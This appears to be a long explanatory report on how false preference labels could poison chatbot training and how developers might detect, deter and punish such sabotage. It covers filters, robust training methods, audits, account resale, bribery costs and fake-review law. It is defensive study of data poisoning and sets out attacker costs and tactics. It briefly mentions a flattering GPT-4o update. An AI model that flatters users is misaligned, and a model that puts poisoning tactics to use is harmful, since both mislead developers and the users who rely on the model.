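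To check a labelling firm, the developer can send some of the same comparisons to a second firm. Suppose the first firm's annotators choose the answer that mentions a certain brand 60% of the time and the second firm's 50% of the time. With 200 comparisons from each firm, that gap is just large enough to be unlikely to arise by chance. The two firms may recruit from different populations, so the gap justifies further investigation but not cancelling a contract. If many of the same people work for both firms, the check will miss whatever those people do wrong.

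### Honest people disagree

All these checks look for labels or annotators that differ from the rest, but honest annotators often disagree. Suppose a developer has a million labels, 10,000 of them false, and uses a filter that catches 90% of the false labels and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | False | Honest | Total | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
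| Discarded | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15% |
| Kept | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 | 0.1% |

The filter cuts the share of false labels in the data tenfold, but only 15% of the labels it discards are false. If 0.2% of the original labels had been false, as in the lower estimate from hotel reviews, rather than 1%, about 3.5% of the discarded labels would be false. With 1% false, the filter could wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of the honest labels if half of those it discards are to be false.

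The filter is more useful against false labels that all push the model in one direction than against random reversals. By the earlier formula, randomly reversing 1% of the labels wastes about 4% of the data, so discarding 5.9% to prevent that would leave the developer slightly worse off. A small number of false labels that all push in one direction can do much more harm.

The filter also does not discard honest labels at random. If one group supplied 5% of the honest labels, or 49,500, the filter could delete all 49,500 and still have an error rate of only 5%. More plausibly, it might flag 40% of the group's labels and about 3% of everyone else's. The group's share of the remaining honest labels would then fall from 5% to about 3.2%.

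A filter that treated dissent as fraud would affect people whose judgements are unusual among the annotators, though not necessarily among the chatbot's users. If most annotators are American, these people might include users in a smaller country who find the favoured answers too effusive. They might also include experts, such as a pharmacist who rejects a fluent but wrong answer about drug doses that most other annotators believed. Such a filter could also have discarded the testers' early doubts about OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o.

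It helps to count the flags against each annotator instead of discarding labels one at a time. Suppose 1,000 people each supplied 1,000 of the labels, and ten of them falsified all of theirs. The filter would flag about 900 labels from each of the ten and an average of 50 from each honest annotator. If instead 100 people each falsified 100 labels, each would get about 135 flags. They would still stand out, because an honest annotator would seldom get more than 65 by chance.

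But an honest annotator from the unusual group would have about 400 flags, more than the people who falsified 100 labels. Counting flags therefore separates saboteurs from typical annotators, but not from unusual ones. To tell saboteurs from honest but unusual annotators, the developer needs other evidence, such as whether the annotator's unusual answers all help the same company or began on a particular date.

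### Training methods that tolerate false labels

A developer can also try to limit the harm from false labels without identifying them. Fu and colleagues found that a version of DPO designed for random mistakes hardly helped against deliberately false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse.

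Reversing a label changes the model more when the two answers are very different than when they are nearly the same. The developer can calculate this effect for each comparison before training, and it doesn't depend on which answer the annotator chose. The method removes the K comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect, where K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. A milder version keeps them but gives them less weight.

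Yang and colleagues tested both versions with 30% of 160,000 labels reversed. They measured how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data (zero means no difference). When the attack concentrated on the most influential comparisons, removing them reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the milder version reduced it to 0.064. Against an attack aimed at a chosen outcome, removal reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118, with training otherwise identical.

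A commercial developer is unlikely to face an attack on 30% of its labels. At attack rates below 20%, the researchers found that the defence could do more harm than the false labels, because it also discards honest comparisons between very different answers, and the model learns a lot from those comparisons. The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards more good data. The main experiments used a far simpler model than a chatbot, with 384 numbers describing each comparison.

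In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what a reward model had learned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which match recognisable ideas. They selected 32 safety-related features from the 16,384 it produced, including one that responded to harmful or discriminatory content. They scored each comparison by how much more strongly the chosen answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer did. A new reward model trained without the lowest-scoring comparisons did better on a safety test.

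The same study illustrates how poisoned data can pass an ordinary quality check. Reversing a small, selected set of labels substantially lowered the reward model's safety score but barely changed its score for general conversation. In their earlier work on preference poisoning, Wu and colleagues tried several defences designed for other kinds of poisoned data and found that they helped little at best.

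SAFER can only find problems with qualities the developer has thought to check. A search for safety features would probably not find labels that make a chatbot long-winded or turn it against a brand. It could also remove honest labels given by people who think chatbots refuse too many harmless requests. Shi and colleagues tested SAFER on reward models with one and three billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial systems.

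The evidence so far suggests that these methods can supplement checks on annotators and suppliers but not replace them. They work best when the developer already knows roughly how many labels are false or what kind of fault to expect.

### A checking routine

An auditor can measure how much the checks miss by planting false labels, as Which? did with its invented company. The developer keeps a private list of the planted labels and removes them before training. If the checks catch 120 of 200 planted labels, they catch about 60% of labels of that kind. If they also find 300 false labels that the auditor didn't plant, the true number of those is probably about 500. This estimate would be too low if real saboteurs were more careful than the auditor.

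The table orders the checks, starting with those that need few resources and cover every label. A warning sign in the last column means the developer should repair that step before relying on later ones.

| Step | What to do | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record sources | Store the account, supplier, time and task with every label | Staff cannot list or delete everything that one account supplied |
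| 2. Test with known answers | Mix test questions into every batch, including on commercially important subjects | Almost everyone passes, even people who do badly in later checks |
| 3. Repeat a sample | Give the same comparisons to several annotators and to a second supplier | Annotators share too few comparisons to rule out chance, or the two suppliers use the same people |
| 4. Count flags by account | Look for accounts with many flags, sudden bursts, or groups that dissent together | The flagged people mostly share a country, language or profession |
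| 5. Get a second opinion | Have trusted annotators from varied backgrounds judge the flagged comparisons without seeing the original labels | They agree with the flagged labels about as often as with unflagged ones |
| 6. Train with and without the suspect data | Compare the two models subject by subject | The overall scores match, but nobody has tested the subject in question |
| 7. Plant false labels | Measure the share that the checks catch, and repeat after every change to the pipeline | The share falls, or stays near 100% because the planted labels are too obvious |

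## Making false feedback expensive to supply

A saboteur has to buy a product to post a verified review of it, but the developer under attack pays for false preference labels. Someone who earns $30 an hour and compares one pair of answers a minute makes 50 cents per label. If that person worked for a rival and handed over the wages, the rival would collect $5,000 for 10,000 false labels. The same number of verified reviews, at the earlier price of $36.12 each, would cost it about $361,000. An accomplice who let software do the clicking would spend little time on the job, so the rival could make a profit on each false label.

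Before collecting any labels, a developer can make false feedback more expensive to supply by choosing who may contribute, how much weight to give each person's feedback and how to pay contributors.

### What a false identity costs

Many websites try to limit each person to one account by texting a code to a phone. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports the price of getting round this check on more than 500 sites. In the year to July 2025, the price averaged $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another.

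These prices are for sites such as Amazon and TikTok, but they are a reasonable guide to what accounts would cost on a chatbot that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from anyone with a phone number. A hundred accounts would cost about $26 with American numbers and $493 with Japanese ones.

The annotation platform Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, requires an identity document and tax details from its workers. Even so, AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. One seller asked $70 for an Outlier account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, and another asked $25 for an Indian account. Some owners rent out their accounts instead. A Kenyan worker said the Canadian owner of the account he used gave him half the earnings.

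The asking prices are weak evidence of what a working account costs. The reporters paid the first seller $100 in two instalments, but he demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. Some accounts do seem to work, though Outlier seems to catch others, since one organiser complained that it had blocked 40 of his. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour for fraud. It did not directly answer the question of whether it can be certain that the people who sign up do the work themselves.

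People who buy Outlier accounts mostly want higher wages, because Outlier pays Americans and Europeans more than Kenyans or Indians. According to Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025), delivery drivers and couriers use a similar market to avoid background checks. A saboteur could buy Outlier accounts from the same sellers that workers use. An identity check at sign-up shows that a real person opened the account, but that person may since have sold it.

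Repeated checks would make resale harder but place some burden on honest workers. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb objects to the biometric checks and tracking that Scale AI's Outlier platform imposes on its more than 900,000 freelancers. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses these practices and contributors agree to them. No regulator had found any wrongdoing when Popular AI (2026) published *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

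### Annotators who let AI do the work

Even the right person may not be doing the work themselves. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey to people on two online marketplaces, Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. From copying, pasting and other behaviour, they estimated that 8% of the 50 Prolific participants had used AI to write answers, compared with 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, but none of those on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some people on Mechanical Turk were running several accounts.

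All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, so a good rating offered little protection. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had the same problem. The researchers hired Mechanical Turk workers with ratings of at least 98% and 1,000 or more completed tasks, but still found several who labelled posts without reading them. They blame customers' reluctance to reject bad work for fear that workers will give them bad reviews in return. They then admitted only workers who had already labelled at least 20 of their posts and agreed with the majority at least half the time.

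Workers caught cheating often face little penalty. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 39% blocked the workers responsible and 30% took no action against anyone.

Work for large AI developers has had similar trouble. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a news report saying that Scale AI struggled to contain "spammy behavior" from unqualified contributors while it was training Google's Gemini. Annotators probably use AI more for the long lists of grading criteria that experts write than for simple comparisons, which take only a click.

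Annotators who use AI usually want to finish sooner, not to sabotage anyone. But the same tools let one person operate many accounts. They could also bias the labels even when nobody intends it. If annotators ask a competitor's chatbot which answer is better, the developer ends up training on the competitor's preferences. Developers who offer annotators AI help themselves face a further difficulty, because the 2025 paper *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people shown an AI's suggestions strongly tend to adopt them.

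The available remedies work best on people with no strong reason to cheat. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no AI use, but such a request is unlikely to stop an annotator who is taking bribes. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse.

### Limiting how much one person counts

If each person may supply only a limited number of labels, a saboteur needs more people:

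cost of identities = (false labels needed / cap per person) × cost of one identity

The table applies this to a developer with 200,000 labels and an attacker who needs 10,000 false ones. It uses the $70 asking price for an Outlier account. The last column assumes that the attacker recruits accomplices instead of buying accounts, and that each accomplice has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the scheme.

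| Cap per person | Annotators the developer needs | Identities the attacker needs | Cost at $70 each | Chance that an accomplice exposes the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 labels | 40 | 2 | $140 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 labels | 200 | 10 | $700 | 1% |
| 500 labels | 400 | 20 | $1,400 | 2% |
| 100 labels | 2,000 | 100 | $7,000 | 9.5% |

Lowering the cap from 500 to 100 costs the attacker another $5,600, but the developer has to recruit and check 1,600 more annotators, which would cost $32,000 at $20 each. The attacker always needs 5% of the workforce, so tightening the cap is an expensive way to make an attacker buy more accounts.

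A cap is more useful because it forces the attacker to trust more people. In the earlier estimates, a small entrant would lose money on sabotage if its chance of being traced exceeded about 0.6%. It could risk the two accomplices needed under a cap of 5,000 labels but not the ten needed under a cap of 1,000, so only the lower cap would deter it. A large developer, with far more to lose, couldn't risk even one accomplice at these odds. Bought accounts weaken this protection because the seller need not know what the buyer wants them for.

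Capping the number of product ratings counted per account achieves very little without an identity check. If a chatbot counted at most ten ratings per account, a saboteur who wanted 1,000 counted would need 100 accounts, which would cost $26.

Random assignment prevents an annotator from concentrating on one subject. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 200,000 labels concerned a rare programming language. An annotator who could choose tasks might single-handedly supply 200 of those 2,000. If the developer assigned tasks at random, only 1% of each annotator's work would concern that language, so supplying 200 labels on it would require 20,000 labels in total, or 20 people who each supplied 1,000.

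However, most of those people would not know the language. Suppose only ten annotators know it, and they would otherwise share the 2,000 labels equally. A cap of 50 each would leave 1,500 labels for everyone else. If the experts judge 90% of close comparisons correctly and the others 70%, then by the formula for noisy labels, four labels from the others are as useful as one from an expert. The developer would then have the equivalent of 875 expert labels instead of 2,000. With no cap and one expert who reversed every answer, it would still have the equivalent of 1,280. In this case the cap does more damage than the saboteur, unless the saboteur uses all their labels to plant the same fault. The developer would do better to assign tasks at random among the ten experts and have two of them judge each of the most important comparisons.

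A cap also changes whose opinions the chatbot learns, even if nobody lies. The exclusions that Ghafouri and colleagues tested moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Developers can relax the cap for people with a good record. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* describes how the company, which pays outside researchers to find security flaws, limits how many reports a newcomer may submit and gives more freedom to those whose reports have proved useful. An annotator might start with a limit of 50 labels and earn a higher one. A saboteur would then have to do honest work first, which would benefit the developer. But an account with a high limit would also be worth more to a saboteur who wanted to buy one.

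Using several suppliers limits what one corrupt firm can do. If a single supplier provided all 200,000 labels, 10,000 false ones would be 5% of its work. If three suppliers shared the work equally, a corrupt one would have to falsify 15% of its labels to do the same harm, which would be easier to notice. The developer would have to compare the suppliers' lists of workers, because an annotator capped at 500 labels could otherwise supply 1,500 by joining all three.

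### Paying for honest answers

Paying annotators by the label rewards speed, so many customers add a bonus for quality. But quality is hard to measure when most comparisons have no correct answer. The finished model's performance is only a late and noisy sign of any one annotator's work, as *How Humans Help LLMs* explains.

One solution is to base annotators' bonuses on a few questions with clear answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people on Prolific each judged nine comparisons and earned a bonus if they got two "golden questions" among them right. For the golden questions, the researchers chose comparisons in which a reward model gave one answer a more than 99.99% chance of being preferred. A saboteur can still answer the obvious questions honestly, collect the bonus, and lie about the rest.

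Peer prediction pays annotators for honesty on questions with no known answer by comparing their responses with one another. A bonus for simple agreement would not work, because it would reward people for guessing the popular answer. Suppose everybody expects 70% of annotators to prefer answer A. Someone who prefers B will suspect that B is more popular than expected, and might lower their estimate for A to 55%. A is still the better guess about what a colleague chose, so an agreement bonus would pay this person to lie and report A.

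Peer prediction treats each label as a forecast of a colleague's choice. A label for B becomes a forecast that the colleague has a 55% chance of choosing A. A label for A becomes a forecast of about 76%, the figure consistent with the other two. The developer then pays

$1 × (1 − (outcome − forecast)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the colleague chose A and 0 otherwise. This formula pays most, on average, to people whose forecasts match their real beliefs. The annotator who prefers B expects about $0.75 for saying so and about $0.71 for saying A.

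The scheme assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models rather than to pay people, calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can replace it. The rule also assumes that the colleague is honest. If most annotators on a question agreed to lie in the same way, lying would earn them the most.

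The incentive is small even where it works. In the example, a lie costs the annotator less than five cents, although the developer pays more than 70 cents per label.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain by lying

Annotators might also lie because they care about how the chatbot behaves. Suppose one annotator values only brevity and another only politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both annotators are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so training favours A. If the first annotator pretends to hate politeness as much as they love brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so training favours B, which the first annotator prefers.

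A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences in this way. The example above comes from a proof in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which shows that existing RLHF methods designed for people with differing preferences are not strategyproof. With one such method, a single dishonest annotator could in the worst case make the chatbot almost worthless to the group.

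They also prove that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method can produce a chatbot that gives annotators, on average, only 1/k of the satisfaction they would get from the best possible one. With 300 annotators, that is 1/300 in the worst case. This follows from a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one voter decide everything or consider only two of the options. The first is bad when that voter disagrees with everyone else, and the second when both options are poor.

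That result covers any possible set of preferences and answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by assuming that a developer can adjust each quality of the chatbot's answers, such as politeness, independently of the others. Their method uses each annotator's labels to estimate how much that person values each quality, then takes the median across annotators. Because these estimates may contain errors, the method chooses the chatbot that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data.

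Suppose three annotators give politeness weights of 0, 0.6 and 1. If the first reports −1 instead of 0, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.2, but the median stays at 0.6. The first annotator could change the median only by reporting a weight above 0.6, which would push the chatbot further from what they want.

Because the weights are estimates, a small gain from lying remains. It is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n the number of labels per annotator, so four times as many labels halve it. The loss in chatbot quality has two parts, proportional to

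√(d/k) and k × √(d/n)

The first part comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as annotators join. The second comes from errors in the estimates, and it grows as annotators join. To double the workforce without increasing the second part, the developer would need four times as many labels from each person, or eight times as many altogether. A cap makes this harder because it spreads the work over many people who each do little. Reward models also use thousands of numbers to describe an answer, so d may be larger than n, and the guarantee would then mean very little.

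The theorem also assumes that annotators lie to get a chatbot they like. A bribed annotator doesn't care what the chatbot is like, so strategyproofness doesn't remove the motive to lie. Using the median still helps. If ten out of 300 annotators reported falsely low weights for politeness, the median would move only five places in the ranking of honest annotators, however low those weights were.

### When a rival offers more

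Payment rules control what the developer pays, and a rival can always pay more. An annotator who cares only about money will accept a bribe for a false label if it exceeds

bonus × fall in the chance of earning it + added risk of losing the account × value of the account

Suppose an honest label has an 80% chance of earning a $0.40 bonus and a false one has a 40% chance. Lying then costs the annotator $0.16 on average. If each false label also adds a 0.1% risk of losing an account worth $500, that costs another $0.50 on average. Any bribe above $0.66 per label would be worth taking, so 10,000 false labels would cost the rival a little over $6,600. In the earlier example, a large developer would gain $375,000 from such an attack.

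The value of the account deters bribery about three times as much as the bonus does, and it may cost the developer less. The bonus costs $64,000 on 200,000 honest labels. Doubling it would cost another $64,000 and raise the minimum bribe by 16 cents, whereas doubling the value of the account would raise the minimum bribe by 50 cents.

An account is valuable if the work pays better than the alternatives and is likely to continue. An annotator who earns $10 an hour more than they could elsewhere, and expects another 50 hours of work, has $500 to lose. Many annotators can't count on the work continuing, and those who expect to be dropped soon have little reason to refuse a bribe. 凤凰网 reports that Katya, the former marketer whom Mercor hired, had been working for two days when her project was suddenly paused, and that a manager announced a few days later that it was over.

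Account resale also weakens the deterrent. If a saboteur could replace a lost account for $70, the 0.1% risk of losing it would cost only $0.07, and the minimum bribe would fall to $0.23.

Punishing honest annotators by mistake also makes false feedback cheaper to supply. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker who earned $20 to $30, was suspended for an unspecified breach before payday and received nothing. If honest labels carried a 0.05% risk of suspension and false ones 0.1%, lying would add half as much risk as it would if honest labels carried none, and the expected loss from each false label would fall from $0.50 to $0.25. A developer that wants annotators to protect their accounts therefore needs a working appeals process as well as a good filter for false labels.

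How much an account must be worth to deter a bribe depends on who is offering it. A small entrant could afford at most $1.25 per label in the earlier example, so an account worth about $1,100 would be enough. A large developer confident that it wouldn't be traced could pay $37.50. To beat that with the bonus alone, the victim would have to offer more than $92 per label. An account would have to be worth about $37,000 to deter the large developer's bribe. Most crowd workers' accounts could not be worth that much, but a lawyer's could if the work paid $100 an hour more than they could earn elsewhere and they expected to do it part-time for a year.

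Giving a small group long-term work seems to conflict with capping each person's share of the data, since each person would supply more of it. The developer can avoid most of this conflict by applying the cap within each subject or training run and keeping the same people on for later ones.

The developer could also offer a reward to annotators who report a bribe. An annotator who supplied 500 false labels at $0.70 each would make $350, so a $5,000 reward would be far more attractive. The developer would pay it only if someone had offered a bribe, and would need evidence because annotators might invent offers to claim the money. If each annotator could supply at most 500 labels, a rival would have to approach at least 20 annotators, any of whom might prefer the reward.

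## Punishing false feedback, and who has reason to do it

An American company that pays for fake reviews can face a penalty of up to $53,088 for each one. The rule that sets this penalty covers only published reviews, so it doesn't apply to the preference labels in an AI developer's private database. Bribing a rival's annotators could still break laws against bribery and fraud, but losing customers would probably cost a large company more than a fine. Punishment also depends on someone wanting to impose it, and a review site or labelling firm may earn more if it only appears strict.

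### What the law bans

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans buying or selling fake reviews, and bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The second ban covers a company that pays for one-star reviews of a competitor. A hotelier who personally writes a false review of a competitor breaks a different part of the rule, which prohibits businesses from creating reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, according to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025).

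The FTC says ordinary customers can't be liable under the rule for what they write, but brokers, public relations firms and people who make a business of selling fake reviews can be.

The rule took effect on October 21, 2024, and the maximum penalty applies to each violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If a court counted every review separately, the six false reviews in the earlier hotel example could cost the attacker up to $318,528, though the court could impose far less. With that maximum added to the assumed $50,000 cost of exposure, the attack would break even at a tracing probability of about 0.4% instead of 3%.

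Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews, which it defines as reviews presented as reflecting a genuine experience when they don't. The definition covers reviews of any product or trader, including competitors and their products. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine offenders up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court.

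The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews "in order to promote products". That wording fits false praise of a trader's own products better than false criticism of a competitor's. A regulator could argue that attacking a competitor promotes the attacker's own products, or could use the EU's rules against denigrating competitors in comparative advertising. When national authorities act together against an offence in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries.

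### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

American enforcement started slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in one case, against Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That month the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the conduct described in the letters included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. The letters also described obtaining reviews from people who had never used the product.

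More cases followed in 2026. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a settlement with TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, and a complaint in May against Premium Home Service. The government alleges that Premium Home Service posed as a chain of local repair businesses but employed no technicians, and that its owner, staff and their relatives gave the invented businesses five stars. In October, Newsroom America reported that a court had halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of defrauding victims of sextortion, partly through deceptive reviews.

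The largest sum came in November, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews. The settlement also covers claims about delivery times and the origin of cotton, so the $100 million was not for misleading reviews alone. Shein did not admit liability.

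Britain's Competition and Markets Authority obtained promises from Google in January 2025 and Amazon in June 2025 to do more against fake reviews. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had used them.

None of the American cases above involved an attack on a competitor. Regulators may see less sabotage because self-promotion is more common and leaves an obvious suspect. They also learn of offences partly from customers' complaints, and a customer whom a false review has driven away from a good hotel will probably never learn that the review was false. A company considering sabotage therefore has little recent enforcement to fear, even where the law clearly forbids it.

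### Whether these laws reach preference labels

The American rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation of a product, service or business that appears on a site for receiving and displaying such evaluations, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the definitions. A preference label doesn't fit this definition because the developer keeps it private. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't fit either, although the rule covers ratings without text.

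A vote on a public leaderboard is a closer case. The site exists to collect and display people's judgements, but it mostly shows the ranking rather than individual votes, and the voter judges two anonymous answers rather than a named product. A court would have to decide whether that is enough.

Other laws fit false labels better, but each has gaps.

| Law | Where it could apply | Main difficulty |
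|---|---|---|
| Contract | An annotator or labelling firm promised honest work | The rival signed nothing, though the developer could sue it for inducing the breach |
| Commercial bribery | A rival pays an annotator to work dishonestly | Somebody has to prove the payment |
| Fraud | An annotator takes wages for labels they know are false | A false preference looks like an unusual opinion |
| Computer misuse | Someone uses another person's account or alters stored labels | A hired annotator has permission to submit labels |
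| Unfair competition | A company harms a competitor by dishonest means | Many of these laws concern statements made to customers |

Bribery law looks like the best fit when a rival pays annotators. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 covers payments between private parties, and many American states have laws against commercial bribery. The prosecutor has to show only that somebody paid the annotator to choose answer B dishonestly, not that B was worse than answer A.

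Compensation alone might be too small to deter anyone. If the developer paid $10 each for 10,000 false labels, a refund would come to $100,000. A large rival would gain $375,000 in the earlier estimate, so it would still profit if it only had to refund the labels. The developer could also claim for retraining and lost customers, but it would have to prove that the false labels caused those losses.

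### Samsung's fine in Taiwan

The one well-known case of a technology company paying people to criticise a competitor ended in a small fine. In April 2013 a website published documents suggesting that Samsung's Taiwanese business had paid people to praise its phones online and criticise those of HTC, a Taiwanese competitor. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission found that Samsung had used hired writers and its own employees to pose as ordinary users. In October it fined Samsung the $340,000 mentioned earlier, and fined the two marketing companies involved smaller amounts.

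Samsung Electronics had just reported a quarterly operating profit of about $9.6 billion, so it earned the amount of the fine in less than five minutes. If Samsung made a profit of $100 on each additional phone, the comments had to lead to only 3,400 more sales to cover the fine, even if the company was certain to be caught. A penalty of 10% of worldwide turnover, the current British maximum, would have been about $20 billion.

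The leak matters as much as the fine because the scheme needed marketing companies, writers and employees, any of whom could have passed on documents. Similarly, any annotator bribed by a rival AI company could expose it.

### Warnings, rankings and lost customers

Review sites can punish a business without going to court, by ranking it lower or putting a warning on its page. Yelp's Consumer Alerts warn readers that somebody tried to manipulate a business's reviews, and Yelp lists suspicious activity on a public page, as Localogy's *Yelp Shines a Light on Review Fraud* explains.

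Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026), in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, studied how people respond to warnings about fake reviews on sites like Yelp and TripAdvisor. They found that consumers penalised the businesses, while the sites' own reputations improved. A George Mason University study covered in Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) also suggests that using fake praise can damage a business's reputation and customers' trust in it.

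Warning consumers about fake reviews may punish a business too harshly. *Red Flag! The Consequences of Alerting Consumer to Fake Reviews* argues that people who see a warning adjust their opinion of the business too much, so the warning can create the kind of bias it was supposed to remove. If 45 of a hotel's 50 reviews are genuine, a traveller who ignores all 50 loses useful information. This overreaction makes warnings a stronger deterrent, but it also makes a mistaken warning more harmful.

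Losing customers deters large businesses more than a fixed fine does, because the loss grows with the business. The table compares the $2 million hotel from the earlier estimate with an AI developer that earns $10 billion, assuming each posted six fake reviews.

| | Hotel | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum American penalty | $318,528 | $318,528 |
| The same as a share of annual revenue | 16% | 0.003% |
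| Maximum British fine | About $400,000 | $1 billion |
| Losing 5% of revenue for a year | $100,000 | $500 million |

In the American hotel study, owners of many hotels did little harm to their neighbours' ratings. A likely reason is that they had more to lose if they were caught. A seller of unbranded humidifiers can abandon a disgraced name and start again, and so can a small AI company that few customers have heard of.

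The evidence on warnings comes from experiments about hotels and restaurants that misled people about themselves. A chatbot company that sabotaged a competitor would not have deceived its customers about its own product, so some of them might not care. Corporate customers would have more reason to leave, because they trust the company with confidential data. The $5 billion cost of exposure assumed in the earlier estimate therefore remains a guess that these experiments can't replace.

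### What shoppers believe about fake reviews

Review sites improve their reputation by exposing fraud, but they may not want to remove all of it. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Ashvin Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) estimates how fake reviews affect shoppers, sellers and Amazon itself. It separates the effect of misinformation, which leads shoppers to buy worse products, from that of mistrust, which leads them to doubt the ratings of honest products.

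The study uses the same Amazon products as the earlier research on Facebook recruitment, along with their close competitors. In their 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues treated reviewers as fake if they had given five stars to several products suspected of using fake reviews. They estimated that these reviewers wrote an average of 47% of the five-star reviews of products whose sellers were caught recruiting reviewers. Removing those reviews would have lowered the products' ratings by an average of 0.7 stars.

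They define a product's quality, q, as the chance that an honest reviewer gives it five stars. If a share θ of a product's reviews are fake, the chance that any one review has five stars is

θ + (1 − θ) × q

The average quality was 0.41 for products that bought fakes and 0.64 for the others. If 47% of its reviews are fake, a product with a quality of 0.41 gets five stars in 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.41, or about 69%, of them, so it looks slightly better than the average product without fakes.

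A sensible shopper who knows about fakes discounts what they see. Suppose a product has 69% five-star reviews, and the shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that it bought fakes and really has a quality of 0.41. The expected quality is

0.40 × 0.41 + 0.60 × 0.69 ≈ 0.58

The shopper still overrates the product if its seller cheated, and underrates it if the seller was honest.

In July 2023, the researchers surveyed 401 people on Prolific. Each person saw ten Amazon product pages and estimated the chance that each product's seller had bought fake reviews for it. The average estimate was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without them, so people could barely tell them apart. Another 100 people could also read the reviews, and did so 86% of the time. Their average estimates were 35.2% and 34.8%, respectively.

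Shoppers were more suspicious of highly rated products, especially those with few reviews. On average, they estimated that sellers buy fake reviews for 31% of Amazon products, compared with 19% in the researchers' data. But they underestimated the share of fake reviews on those products, at 38%.

The payment scheme weakens these results somewhat. Respondents who answered x% received x cents if fake reviews had been bought for the product and 100 − x cents if not. Someone who believed the chance was 40% would earn an average of 52 cents by answering 40, but 60 cents by answering zero. Typical answers were near 40%, so many people evidently didn't exploit this, but the money gave them no reason to report their beliefs accurately. Respondents also gave an average 11% chance that fake reviews had been bought for an Amazon gift card.

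### What fake reviews do to a marketplace

The next step was a model of demand, which Gandhi and colleagues fitted to 81,364 weekly observations of products' sales, prices and ratings. In simplified form, a product's appeal to a shopper is

weight on quality × expected quality − weight on price × price + other features

The other features include the product's age and its place in the search results. Each shopper weighs the features differently and buys the most appealing product, or nothing. In the model, a 10% rise in expected quality increases a typical product's sales by about 15%, and a 10% price rise cuts them by roughly 19% on average.

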